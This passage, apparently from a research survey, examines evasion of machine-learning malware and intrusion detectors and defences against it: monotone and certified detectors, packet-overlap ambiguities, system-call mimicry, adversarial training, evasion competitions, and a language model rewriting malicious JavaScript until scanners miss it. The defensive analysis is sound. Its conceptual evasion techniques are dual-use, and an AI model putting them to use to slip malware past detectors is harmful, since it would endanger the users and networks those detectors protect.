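| MalSets without monotone layer | 48.1 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Monotone Drebin | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

MalSets did best under both attacks, but two detectors that learned from the attacks came close and scored higher when there was no attack. A defender who expects little evasion and can get altered samples labelled quickly might prefer one of those two. MalSets has the advantage before an analyst has received and labelled any attacked samples, because its protection doesn't depend on them.

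Premise 2 is therefore false for additive attacks in practice as well as in theory. MalSets became robust by training on ordinary apps, and its F1 was comparable to that of established detectors. The result does not refute premise 1, because MalSets was designed for one particular set of attacker capabilities.

### Certificates for a limited number of edits

Monotone detectors resist any number of changes of one kind, whereas another method covers any kind of change to a file's bytes, up to a limited number. It produces a *certificate*, which guarantees that no set of changes within the limit can alter the detector's output for a particular file.

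Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, obtain such certificates by deleting most of the file at random:

1. Delete each byte with a fixed probability p, for example 99.5%, and let an ordinary detector classify what remains.
2. Repeat this thousands of times and record the share μ of results that are "malicious".
3. Flag the file if μ is above a threshold, normally one half.

Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains is exactly what would have remained of the original file. The replaced bytes can affect the detector's answer only in the other cases, which make up a share 1 − pʳ of the total. Even if every one of those answers changes from "malicious" to "harmless", the new share μ′ satisfies

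μ′ ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ).

The file stays flagged as long as the right-hand side is at least one half. With p at 99.5%, this holds for up to 138 replaced bytes if all the votes on the original file are "malicious", and up to 101 if 90% are. Huang and colleagues prove that insertions and deletions do no more damage than replacements, so the same limit applies to any mixture of the three.

The calculation needs no examples of attacks and no knowledge of how the underlying detector works. It uses an estimate of μ from a sample of random deletions, so the certificate holds only with a chosen high probability. Between 1,000 and 10,000 runs of the detector are enough for one file, while checking every possible set of 128 edits directly would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

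A higher deletion probability allows more edits but leaves the detector less to examine. The table gives the results for MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes, on a public collection of Windows programs. Accuracy is the share of all unaltered files that the detector classifies correctly.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median number of edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | No certificate |
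| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

At 99.5%, the detector receives only one byte in 200 but loses just 2.4 points of accuracy. On a second collection, accuracy fell much further, from 98.9% to 92.1% when the detector tolerated a median of 22 edits and to 86.9% when it tolerated 68. Lowering the threshold for "malicious" helps, because attackers rarely want harmless files to look dangerous. On the first collection, this raised the median for malicious files to as many as 582 edits without reducing accuracy.

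Even so, 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the collection. Huang and colleagues point out that small changes can matter, because 83% of the matches between a sample of files and a widely used set of hand-written detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But an attacker who adds an advertising library or a game engine inserts far more than 137 bytes.

The main dispute about this approach concerns the size limit. An altered image has to look like the original to a person, which restricts how much an attacker can change it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* argues that malware has no such restriction, because its victims never look at the bytes and only need to run the program. Huang and colleagues had earlier argued that the number of edits is a reasonable measure of an attacker's effort, because many attacks build up their changes step by step. That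 is true of the attacks they consider, but appending a large block of data takes almost no effort.

Random deletion also gave some protection beyond the certified limit. Four of six published attacks were least successful against the detector with random deletion, although most of the six made far more changes than the certificates cover. This extra protection was shown only by experiment, and a stronger attack could defeat it.

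Other certificates have similar limits. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors against inserted or overwritten blocks of data. The share of files with a correct and certified answer falls as the block grows, and reaches zero when the inserted data is as large as the original program. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) certifies a detector against limited changes to its feature list. One change to a program can alter many features, so it is hard to tell how much rewriting such a certificate covers. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the deletion probability to the length of the input and gets much larger guarantees, but was tested only on text.

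### Where the constraint comes from

Every guarantee in this section assumes a list of changes that the attacker can make. The defender still models the attacker, but with a constraint instead of generated attacks.

In principle, this approach can handle more than additions. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that any detector which resists a set of changes completely can be rewritten as a monotone detector with different features. For example, the detector's own verdict can serve as a feature, with 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless", because no permitted change can lower it from 1 to 0. However, the theorem doesn't help anyone find suitable features when they don't already have a robust detector.

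For some changes, it is easy to find features that stay the same. Windows has several functions that do nearly the same job, and an attacker can replace one with another. This lowers the count for the first function, so a monotone detector that uses that count is no longer safe. The sum of the two counts stays the same, so the detector can use that instead.

The same paper describes ERDALT, a system that learns such combinations from examples. It compares programs before and after an attacker's changes, then looks for combinations of features that none of the changes lowered. After learning from 1,033 altered programs, it resisted all eight attacks on 96% of the malware, about the same share as adversarial training did. A simpler method, which discards every feature that any of the changes lowered, stopped all the attacks when combined with a random forest.

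These methods depend on attack tools, but less strongly than premise 2 requires. ERDALT needs examples of how a change affects a program's features, but the altered programs don't have to evade a detector. A defender could in principle measure the effect on harmless programs. However, if the examples leave out a kind of change, the resulting detector is not guaranteed to resist it.

MalSets has a gap of this sort by design, because its proof assumes that every feature of the original app is still visible in the altered one. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove or disguise features, but leave both outside the study. In the invented detector, malware that hides its messaging call from the feature extractor lowers its score from 3 to 1, which is below the threshold of 2.5, and escapes detection. A monotone detector does not prevent this, because its score can fall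 when a feature disappears. The proof also does not cover *poisoning*, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by planting suspicious features in harmless apps.

A mistake in the constraint can be small and easy to miss. Windows programs can load a library at startup or later while running, and the detector that Incer and colleagues started from had a separate feature for each method. An attacker can switch from one method to the other, which turns off the first feature and leaves the malware working, even though each feature looks safe on its own because malware usually needs the libraries it loads. Incer and colleagues noticed this and merged the two features. If they had kept the features separate, their detector would still have been monotone, but an attacker could have lowered its score with a routine change to the program.

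## Evasion and hardening in intrusion detection

A malware detector usually analyzes a finished file, whereas an intrusion detection system analyzes events as they happen. Network systems inspect *packets*, the small units of data that computers exchange, and host systems record what programs do on one machine. Attackers can add harmless activity to these events too, but they can also change their timing and order. Some attackers exploit differences between the data the detector receives and what happens on the target machine. Training on generated attacks cannot supply information that the detector never receives, so defenders have addressed those differences in other ways.

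### What an attacker can change in traffic

Many learned network detectors never look inside packets. They use *flow records*, each of which summarises one exchange between two machines. Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort the features in these records by how much control an outside attacker has over them:

- The attacker directly controls the duration of the exchange and the number of packets and bytes sent, by adding delays, extra packets or padding.
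- Total packets, total bytes and all the rates follow from other features.
- The attacker cannot change the target's replies, the protocol or the port numbers.

Suppose an infected camera sends 10 packets to a server in 10 seconds and receives 5 replies. The attacker could take twice as long or send 10 extra packets.

| Feature | Original | Twice as slow | Ten extra packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 s | 20 s | 10 s |
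| Packets sent | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Replies | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total packets | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Packets sent per second | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Replies per second | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Slowing down halves the rate of replies, although the attacker doesn't send them. An artificial attack that lowers only the sending rate can't occur in real traffic, because that rate is always the number of packets sent divided by the duration. Keeping the number of replies constant is a simplification, since a real server may answer some of the extra packets. Those replies would create side-effect features for network attackers, much like those of transplanted code.

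The attack's purpose also limits how it can be disguised. A flood of requests that slows down enough to look normal no longer overwhelms its target, and a program that guesses passwords has to keep guessing. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) add in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* that changes that violate the protocol may interrupt the connection or attract attention.

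### When the monitor and the target read traffic differently

Signature-based systems look inside packets, but a message may arrive in several pieces, some of them out of order or duplicated. The receiving computer reassembles the pieces, and a monitor that sees a copy of the traffic has to do the same. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed that attackers can exploit any difference between the two reassembled messages.

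Suppose a signature looks for the word "steal", and the attacker sends overlapping pieces that give different values for the word's fourth letter. If the monitor keeps the older version and the target keeps the newer one, the monitor reads "steel" and raises no alarm, but the target reads "steal".

Identical packets can be harmful to one computer and harmless to another, so more training data would not solve this problem. The monitor needs information about how the target will treat the packets. Even the target's operating system may not be enough to predict this, since a computer that runs out of memory discards packets it would normally accept.

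Ptacek and Newsham tested four widely used products and evaded all of them. None of the products recognised a known attack that arrived in fragments. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that some problems had no obvious solution unless the monitor had a second source of information about which packets the target accepted. They also called for much more thorough testing, since some faults affected even ordinary traffic.

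Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed removing the ambiguity before traffic reaches the monitor or the target. Their *normalizer* sits on the connection into a network and rewrites packets that computers could interpret differently. If two copies of the same data disagree, for instance, it can replace the later copy with the earlier one, so the monitor and the target both read "steel". They found more than 70 such corrections by examining how each field in the packet headers could cause ambiguity.

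Normalization has drawbacks. A normalizer can raise the counter that limits how far a packet can travel, so that packets the monitor sees also reach the target, but this breaks a common tool for diagnosing network faults. The normalizer also has to remember earlier packets, and attackers can try to exhaust its memory. Handley and colleagues found at least one ambiguity that normalization could not resolve.

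They also considered having the monitor follow every possible interpretation, but twenty ambiguous pieces with two readings each would produce 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of the message. Raising an alarm whenever traffic is ambiguous is simpler, but harmless traffic is ambiguous often enough to cause false alarms.

Two widely used open-source monitors, Suricata and Snort, let operators specify how each computer on the network reassembles data. The settings come from tests published in 2005 and 2007. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) tested all nine ways two pieces of data can overlap, to check whether monitors still agreed with current operating systems. Some operating systems had changed their behaviour since the earlier tests, and Suricata, Snort and a third monitor, Zeek, all remained open to evasion.

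An intrusion detection system that handles overlapping pairs of pieces the same way as a host can still differ from it when three pieces overlap. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) describes tests in which Suricata and Snort handled every overlapping pair the same way as recent versions of Windows, Debian and OpenBSD. With three overlapping pieces, only Snort and Windows still agreed in every case.

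In all this work, the remedy is to remove an ambiguity or match the target's behaviour. Ptacek and Newsham sent the signature of a known attack to see whether each product would report it. Aubard and colleagues later used harmless text and only compared how different systems reconstructed it, so their tests needed neither malicious content nor a detector trained on attacks. But a list of the cases in which a monitor and its target interpret traffic differently is also useful to an attacker, so the defensive and offensive knowledge are largely the same here, even if the defender never builds an attack.

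### Hiding among normal system calls

Programs use *system calls* to ask the operating system for services, such as opening a file or sending data. A host detector can record which sequences of calls are normal for a program and raise an alarm when unfamiliar ones appear. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied one such detector, pH, which examined six consecutive calls at a time. In a *mimicry attack*, an attacker who already controls a program surrounds the harmful calls with others so that the whole sequence looks normal.

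A simpler detector that looks at two calls at a time shows how this works. Suppose a program normally repeats the sequence "open, read, write, close". An attacker wants it to open the password file and write to it, but "open, write" is an unfamiliar pair. If the attacker inserts a read and ignores the result, the sequence becomes "open, read, write", and both of its pairs are familiar.

The attacker has only added a call, but doing so has removed the suspicious pair from the detector's features. So a monotone detector that uses pairs of calls would not be safe against added activity. It would need features that later calls cannot remove, such as whether the program has ever opened the password file.

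Wagner and Soto turned the search for mimicry attacks into a precise calculation. Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists if and only if

A ∩ M ≠ ∅,

that is, if at least one sequence belongs to both sets. They described both sets as finite-state machines, which allowed a program to check for an overlap in less than a second and produce an example if there was one. Within this model, the program is a perfect oracle, since it either finds an evasion or proves that none exists.

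The proof covers only the attacks included in M. Wagner and Soto started with an existing attack on a file server and allowed the program to insert harmless calls, but it found no sequence that matched the record of normal behaviour. They then removed steps that an attacker could do without and replaced the final goal with a similarly harmful one. This time the program found a perfect match, a sequence of more than 100 calls of which only eight carried out the attack.

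Wagner and Soto studied one attack on one server program. They checked the sequence against the record of normal behaviour but did not build or run the finished attack. Their result shows that the weakness exists, but not how often real attackers could use it.

They recommended that detectors also record the details of each call and whether it failed, and that the record of normal behaviour be as narrow as possible. In the example, a detector with a record of the files the program normally opens would flag the password file, however many reads the attacker inserted. These measures make A smaller rather than train the detector on examples from M. A generated attack helped show which information was missing, but the remedy doesn't require thousands of such attacks.

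Mimicry can still work against detectors that use more context. In 2023 Goyal and colleagues extended it to newer detectors that analyse graphs of system activity, such as which program wrote to which file.

### Adversarial training on flow records

Recent studies of learned network detectors rely more heavily on generated attacks. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested fifteen detectors on NF-UQ-NIDS, a collection of flow records from several datasets. Alatawi used eight standard methods to alter malicious records to fool a surrogate neural network, then tried the altered records on the other detectors. The average share of malicious records caught fell from 87% to 67% when the test included altered ones.

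Alatawi then trained a detector made of many decision trees to sort records into normal traffic, ordinary attacks and altered attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 41% to 3%. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of detector, because this type had been the hardest to evade even without hardening. The training and test attacks also came from the same eight methods, so it is unclear how well the detector would work against attacks made with other methods.

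These attacks changed lists of numbers, and Alatawi presents the results as a study of features, not of attacks that someone could send as packets. This could make the test too easy. If an attack changes a rate but not the duration or packet count, a detector can learn to recognise the contradiction. It would then score well without getting better at detecting attacks in real traffic, where the numbers always agree.

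*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) limited its attacks to features an attacker can change, but the attacks still existed only as feature lists. It used two common datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. NSL-KDD is a 2009 cleaned-up version of data from a 1999 competition, so good results on it are weak evidence about current networks.

Their detector combines several classifiers with an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal traffic and flags anything it reproduces badly as suspicious. Adversarial training raised the detection rate from 77.8% to 93.0% on NSL-KDD and from 86.2% to almost 100% on UNSW-NB15. These rates appear to be for unaltered attacks. When another neural network generated altered attacks, the hardened detector caught 87.6% of them on NSL-KDD and 91.2% on UNSW-NB15.

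The high detection rate on UNSW-NB15 probably came with many false alarms. The detector classified only 77.7% of unaltered records correctly, so if it missed almost no attacks in that test, more than a fifth of all the records were harmless ones that it flagged. A simple classifier without adversarial training, which labels each record according to its closest matches in the training data, had a higher F1 score on this dataset, both with and without altered attacks. Soltani and colleagues describe training on one attack method and testing on the other, but do not report separate results for those tests.

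*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) came closer to real traffic with PANDA, an attack that converts 235 packets into an image and changes only the parts that represent the time between packets. The altered images fooled an autoencoder. But when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved them as ordinary packet files and read the files back, the autoencoder's scores returned almost to those of the original attacks.

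The files store times in whole microseconds, and each packet has to come after the previous one, so saving the traffic erased many of the tiny changes. A real network would also add its own delays. An attack that is valid in principle can therefore fail before it reaches the detector, even if it changes only what the attacker controls.

Bunzel and Siwakoti also built two checks for altered timing. The first measures how much of the autoencoder's error falls in the timing part of the image, and caught 99.7% of the altered samples. The second learns normal timing patterns from unaltered traffic, and caught 98.6%. Both had very few false alarms. The second check did not need attacks for training, but Bunzel and Siwakoti already knew that PANDA changes only the timing.

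Both results have serious limits. The 99.7% was measured on images in the computer's memory that nobody had converted into traffic. The same check caught only 28% of altered port scans involving one smart bulb. The 98.6% was measured on saved packet files, and the original detector would probably have flagged most of them anyway because the changes no longer fooled it. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed that the attacker did not know about the checks, and acknowledge that an attacker could try changing other parts of the packets.

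None of these three studies shows that a hardened detector can resist an unfamiliar attack sent as real traffic. Training on feature lists may still help, as it did in the botnet experiments of Dyrmishi and colleagues, but only tests with real traffic can confirm this. The results of such tests may be less impressive. Soltani and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues in which attacks on the traffic itself evaded detectors more than 97% of the time, and a defence reduced that rate only to 50%.

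### Repairing rules from observed attacks

A defender can also learn from the variants that attackers actually use. Li, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *GRIDAI*, used language models to write and repair Suricata rules for attacks on websites. Amazon has a system in which "red" agents generate attack variants for "blue" agents to detect, but GRIDAI generates no attacks. It processes each observed attack as follows:

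1. Suricata checks the sample against the existing rules. If one of them raises an alarm, no new rule is necessary.
2. Otherwise, a language model compares the sample with known attacks and decides whether it is a variant of one of them.
3. The model repairs the existing rule if the sample is a variant, and writes a new rule if it is not.
4. Suricata tests the result. A repaired rule has to catch both the new sample and a stored example of the earlier attack. If it fails, the model tries again.

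The main experiment used traffic from a cyber defence exercise. Li and colleagues gave GRIDAI 75 attack samples of 43 types, then tested it on 216 other attacks and more than 18,000 harmless samples. They removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | Attacks detected | Duplicate alerts | False alarms | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.4% | 12.7% | 0% | 27 |
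| New rules only, no repairs | 94.4% | 66.8% | 1.4% | 73 |
| No testing in Suricata | 72.2% | 12.8% | 0.1% | 43 |
| No stored examples | 86.6% | 14.2% | 0.9% | 47 |

Repairing rules barely improved detection, but it kept the rule set small and avoided many duplicate alerts. Testing the rules improved detection much more. The best of three earlier automatic methods, learning from the same few samples, detected only 19.9% of attacks.

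The model correctly chose to repair a rule in 96.9% of the cases that called for it. It correctly chose to write a new rule in only 60.5% of the cases that called for one, partly because some of the public rules used as the standard look for the same text, so GRIDAI could cover those attacks with a single rule.

The test of GRIDAI was easier than defending against an adaptive attacker. Li and colleagues had used the public rules to select the attack samples, so existing rules already caught every attack in the test. The language model's training data may also have included many of those rules. No attacker examined GRIDAI's rules and looked for a way around them.

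Even so, the design shows how a defender can get examples of attacks without a model that generates them, which weakens premise 5. As in Montasser and colleagues' live-attacker case, the protection depends on discovering each successful attack, and GRIDAI starts only after someone has identified a sample as malicious.

New detection rules can be slow to arrive. Li and colleagues note that 11 days passed between the disclosure of the vulnerability used by the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 and the wide distribution of rules to detect it. A language model can shorten the time it takes to write a rule, but not the time it takes to notice an attack that existing rules miss.

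## Testing a robustness claim with an adaptive attacker

Li, Duan and colleagues built GRIDAI without generating attacks, but its robustness is unknown without a test against an adaptive attacker. Premise 2 concerns only how a defender builds a detector. Even where the premise is false, the defender may need generated attacks to find out whether the finished detector is robust.

### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

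*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes robustness as a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works. Ordinary accuracy is an average, so a few thousand random samples are enough to estimate it. Robustness depends on the worst case, which random samples can easily miss. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for such inputs deliberately.

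Another weakness of a fixed set of evasive samples is that they were made to fool a different detector. Suppose a piece of malware scores 3 on the invented detector, and attackers can lower the score by adding an ad library (−1), a settings screen (−1), a game engine (−1.5) or a map viewer (−1). The defender collects 100 evasive apps, notices that they all contain the ad library, the settings screen and the game engine, and sets the game engine's weight to 0. Each app now scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the detector flags all 100.

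An attacker who sees the new weights replaces the game engine with the map viewer. The score falls to 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and the detector misses every app. The attack success rate was 0% on the fixed set but is 100% for this attacker. Similarly, attackers that had stopped learning made hardened detectors look safer in McFadden and colleagues' drift test.

Carlini and colleagues therefore ask defenders to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and then to try every attack that might defeat the defence under those conditions. Running existing attacks with their usual settings is not enough, because researchers tuned them against earlier defences. The tester should also know how the defence works, because *Kerckhoffs' principle*, a rule from cryptography, holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows its design.

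The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out from the system's answers. Fresh random numbers for each file meet both conditions, and certificates based on random deletion rely on them. A fixed random number added to every score is not an acceptable secret, because an attacker can calculate it by comparing the actual scores with the expected ones.

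Testers also have to respect the limits stated in a claim. The MalSets guarantee covers only added features, so evading MalSets by hiding a feature doesn't disprove it, but does show that the guarantee may be of limited use.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test against an adaptive attacker, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and defeated all of them. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

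One of the thirteen keeps only the largest values in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the output jump, so an attack that follows the slope of the score gets no useful direction. The evasions still exist, as they did for the neural networks in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already described this kind of false robustness and defeated seven of the nine defences it examined.

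Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the defenders had tried. But no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If so, testing a defence takes a skilled person as well as a program. They were judging the tools of 2020, however, and their evidence came from attacks that make limited numerical changes to an input. REPLICANT has since learned to adapt its choices to individual malware detectors, although people still had to supply its code fragments. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also tested published defences of language models with adaptive attacks, which got past them.

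### Competitions between attackers and defenders

From 2019 to 2022, the annual Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition tested detectors against human attackers. According to the security company CUJO AI (2020), contestants in the first year had full knowledge of the malware detectors they attacked. In 2020 the organisers added a contest for defenders and kept the details of two of the three detectors secret.

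Each defender had to submit a detector that caught at least 90% of ordinary malware, flagged at most 1% of harmless files and answered within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 pieces of Windows malware and tried to get them past the detectors without breaking them. Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, describe the winning defence, PEberus, which flags a file if any of its parts does:

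- Four sets of decision trees use EMBER's features, without those from the file header, which attackers can easily rewrite.
- A monotone detector counts short byte patterns, so added content cannot lower its score.
- Hand-written signatures catch well-known malware families.
- Simple checks look for signs that someone has padded the file.
- A record of earlier detections lets the system flag new files that closely resemble them.

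Quiring and colleagues did not train any of these parts on generated attacks. They analysed what attackers could change and ran some preliminary tests to find features that were easy to manipulate.

The organisers compared the detectors on altered files that still worked and had fooled at least one of them. Of these files, 23% evaded PEberus, 58% evaded the other entry and 94% evaded a baseline detector built on EMBER's features. An automated attack that added harmless content never got past PEberus. But one team evaded it with all 50 malware samples, so the 23% average understates the risk from an attacker like this team. The team hid the malicious code inside another program, where static analysis could not read it. These files also passed the monotone detector, whose guarantee does not cover concealment.

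The team needed only 741 queries, partly because it first tested its changes on its own detectors. It had also submitted the other entry in the defenders' contest.

Checking that altered malware still works proved difficult even for the organisers of an evasion competition. According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), a software fault in the last five days of the contest made the system accept every file as working malware, even files that crashed. The apparent winner lost first place when the organisers corrected the results.

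In 2021 contestants made almost 90,000 submissions against six detectors. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the best detectors missed less than 0.2% of them. That rate is a share of attempts, not of pieces of malware. The leading attackers each got between 25 and 32 pieces of malware past all six detectors. The share of malware that eventually gets through is a better measure of the danger, because an attacker can discard a thousand failed versions of a file if the next one works.

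The two leading attackers of 2021 had also built the two leading defences. CUJO AI thinks that knowing their own detectors gave them a slight advantage. The overlap is weak evidence that a good defender has to be a good attacker, because anyone can evade a detector more easily after building it, and different teams won the attack and defence contests in 2020.

### Collected malware that scanners first missed

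A defender can also test a detector on evasive malware that is already in circulation. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) tracked files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Among these were 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. When VirusTotal rescanned them at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one. Joyce and colleagues kept these files out of the training data as a "challenge set".

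They trained a standard detector on 2.6 million other files. In the ordinary test, it caught 94.5% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. To compare its performance on different kinds of malware, they used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about the share of test files that are malicious. Each test used the same 303,000 harmless files.

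| Malware in the test | Share of files that are malicious | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training data | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The score drops on the challenge set partly because malware is rare there, which lowers precision. But malware was even rarer in the test on unfamiliar families, and the detector still scored 0.899. The challenge files were therefore unusually hard to detect, even though their creators could not have tested them against the detector, which didn't exist yet.

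This test requires no attack generator, but it has limitations. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless if no scanner flagged it even in the later scan, so the challenge set excludes the most successful evasions. Some of its files may also have escaped detection because they were new, rather than because someone altered them to fool a detector. Since the set is fixed, good results on it cannot show how a detector would fare against an attacker who adapts to that detector.

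### Do real attackers work this way?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that research on evasion has drifted away from what attackers do. Many published attacks follow the *gradient*, or slope, of a detector's score. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of over 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

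Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. The researchers went through half of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. These probably didn't involve gradients, though the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove this. Their sample excluded any page that the detector had confidently classified as harmless, so it may have missed the best evasions.

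The head of AI at the security company Sophos, quoted in the paper, offers an economic explanation. He says that calculating an evasion is cheap, but building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable trace is expensive. He bet that if criminals used most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within hours and force the criminals to rewrite their tool. Real systems also have several layers. Facebook tries to stop automated activity before it reaches the content classifiers, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them.

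*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the same objection for network detectors, which outsiders normally cannot inspect or query. It cites earlier work arguing that the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the detector, and it says that most defences against gradient-based attacks achieve too little in this field to justify the resources they use.

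This is a good reason to test simple attacks, but it concerns the attacker's strategy more than the capability set. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best. McFadden and colleagues compared strategies and found that random choice was also fairly effective. A test that uses gradients can therefore expose weaknesses that real attackers would find by trial and error.

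Automation also changes which attacks are worth the effort. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) points out that optimisation programs can produce evasive files in large numbers. The 2021 competition also had a phishing contest, in which four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The table shows three of these teams, using Apruzzese and colleagues' analysis.

| Place | Queries | How the team worked |
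|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two experts, who finished on day 42 |
| Third | 608 | One expert, who finished on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The automated attack came last of the four because the contest rewarded teams for using few queries. A criminal who cares more about saving time than saving queries might prefer it, unless the defender limits queries. The Sophos argument also depends on how long it takes to rewrite a blocked tool. If software can do this quickly and cheaply, the attacks that criminals used in 2022 are a poor guide to what they will use next.

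### Which claims need an attack generator

Whether a defender needs generated attacks depends on what the defender claims.

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| No additive attack can evade the detector | A proof |
| Real attackers only add features | Collected malware, which can refute the claim |
| The detector catches evasive malware already in circulation | Recently collected malware that the defender did not use in training |
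| An attacker who knows the detector will rarely evade it by any available change | Attacks by people or programs on the finished detector, unless a proof covers every such change |

A proof about additive attacks still depends on correct software. The defender can test the software without malware by adding random features to ordinary programs and checking that the score never falls. The proof also assumes that attackers can only add features, and a single working file that conceals its malicious code would disprove that assumption.

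Without a proof, a claim about adaptive attackers needs an attack oracle, human or automated. One successful attack shows that an evasion exists, but how much a failed search shows depends on the tester's ability. The tester doesn't have to be the defender. In the competition, outsiders found the weakness that PEberus's designers had left open. The need for testing therefore doesn't support premise 5, because a filtered model could build a detector and someone else could carry out the attacks.

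Unless a proof covers the detector, the model would need that help again after every update, because retraining can create new weaknesses.

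## Language models as generators of attack variants

A defender who wants to train or test a detector against an adaptive attacker needs a source of attacks. According to premise 4, making working attacks takes offensive knowledge that filtering removes. How much knowledge it takes depends on the generator. Many generators alter existing malware, such as samples from a collection, and check that the result still does harm, for example by running it in a sandbox. The changes can come from a fixed list, a program that searches such a list, or a language model that rewrites the code. Some language models can also write a malicious program from a description alone.

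### Mechanical changes and guided search

The simplest generators apply changes from a list without consulting the detector. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this approach on 1,000 malicious files detected by MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. Appending up to 100 kilobytes of random bytes helped none of the files evade detection, and appending bytes from harmless files helped at most 1%. When the attack chose the bytes using the gradient of the detector's score, 2.6% of files evaded detection with one added kilobyte and 16.8% with ten.

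The guided attack made the same kind of change as the random one, so its advantage came from information about the detector. Running the guided attack requires access to the detector, standard machine learning software and the knowledge that a program still works with extra data added at the end, none of which is specific to attacks.

Success also varies between detectors of the same design. In the same study, an attack on an old part of the file header worked on 0.1% of files, because the header had almost no effect on the detector's output. Rullo used an attack on that part of the header against another MalConv network and found evasive versions of about a third of the malware.

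All eleven of Rullo's techniques came from a free research library. The most productive one inserts pieces of harmless programs and uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the most successful changes. It uses only the detector's output, yet it failed on only 3.5% of the malware. Learned search needs little more, since the attacker that McFadden and colleagues trained was given no knowledge of malware at the start, although people had prepared its code fragments.

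Whoever writes the list of changes has to know which parts of a program can be altered without breaking it. Software engineers need the same knowledge to write compilers, installers and tools that compress programs. Once the list exists, the search requires no understanding of what the malware does.

### Rewriting code with a language model

A fixed list of changes contains only those its designers thought of. A language model can also rewrite code in new ways. For example, it could replace a loop that adds up numbers with a built-in function that gives the same result.

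*Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2024), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, was an early test of this idea on malware. The test targeted the company's own detector of malicious JavaScript. A language model made routine edits to each script, such as renaming variables, and a separate tool discarded any edit that changed the script's behaviour. The system kept the remaining version with the lowest malware score and continued editing from it.

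The rewriting changed the detector's verdict to "harmless" for 88% of a few hundred scripts. In one example, three edits lowered the score of a password-stealing script from almost 1 to less than 0.01. Thirteen products on VirusTotal had flagged the original script, but none flagged the new version, even four days later.

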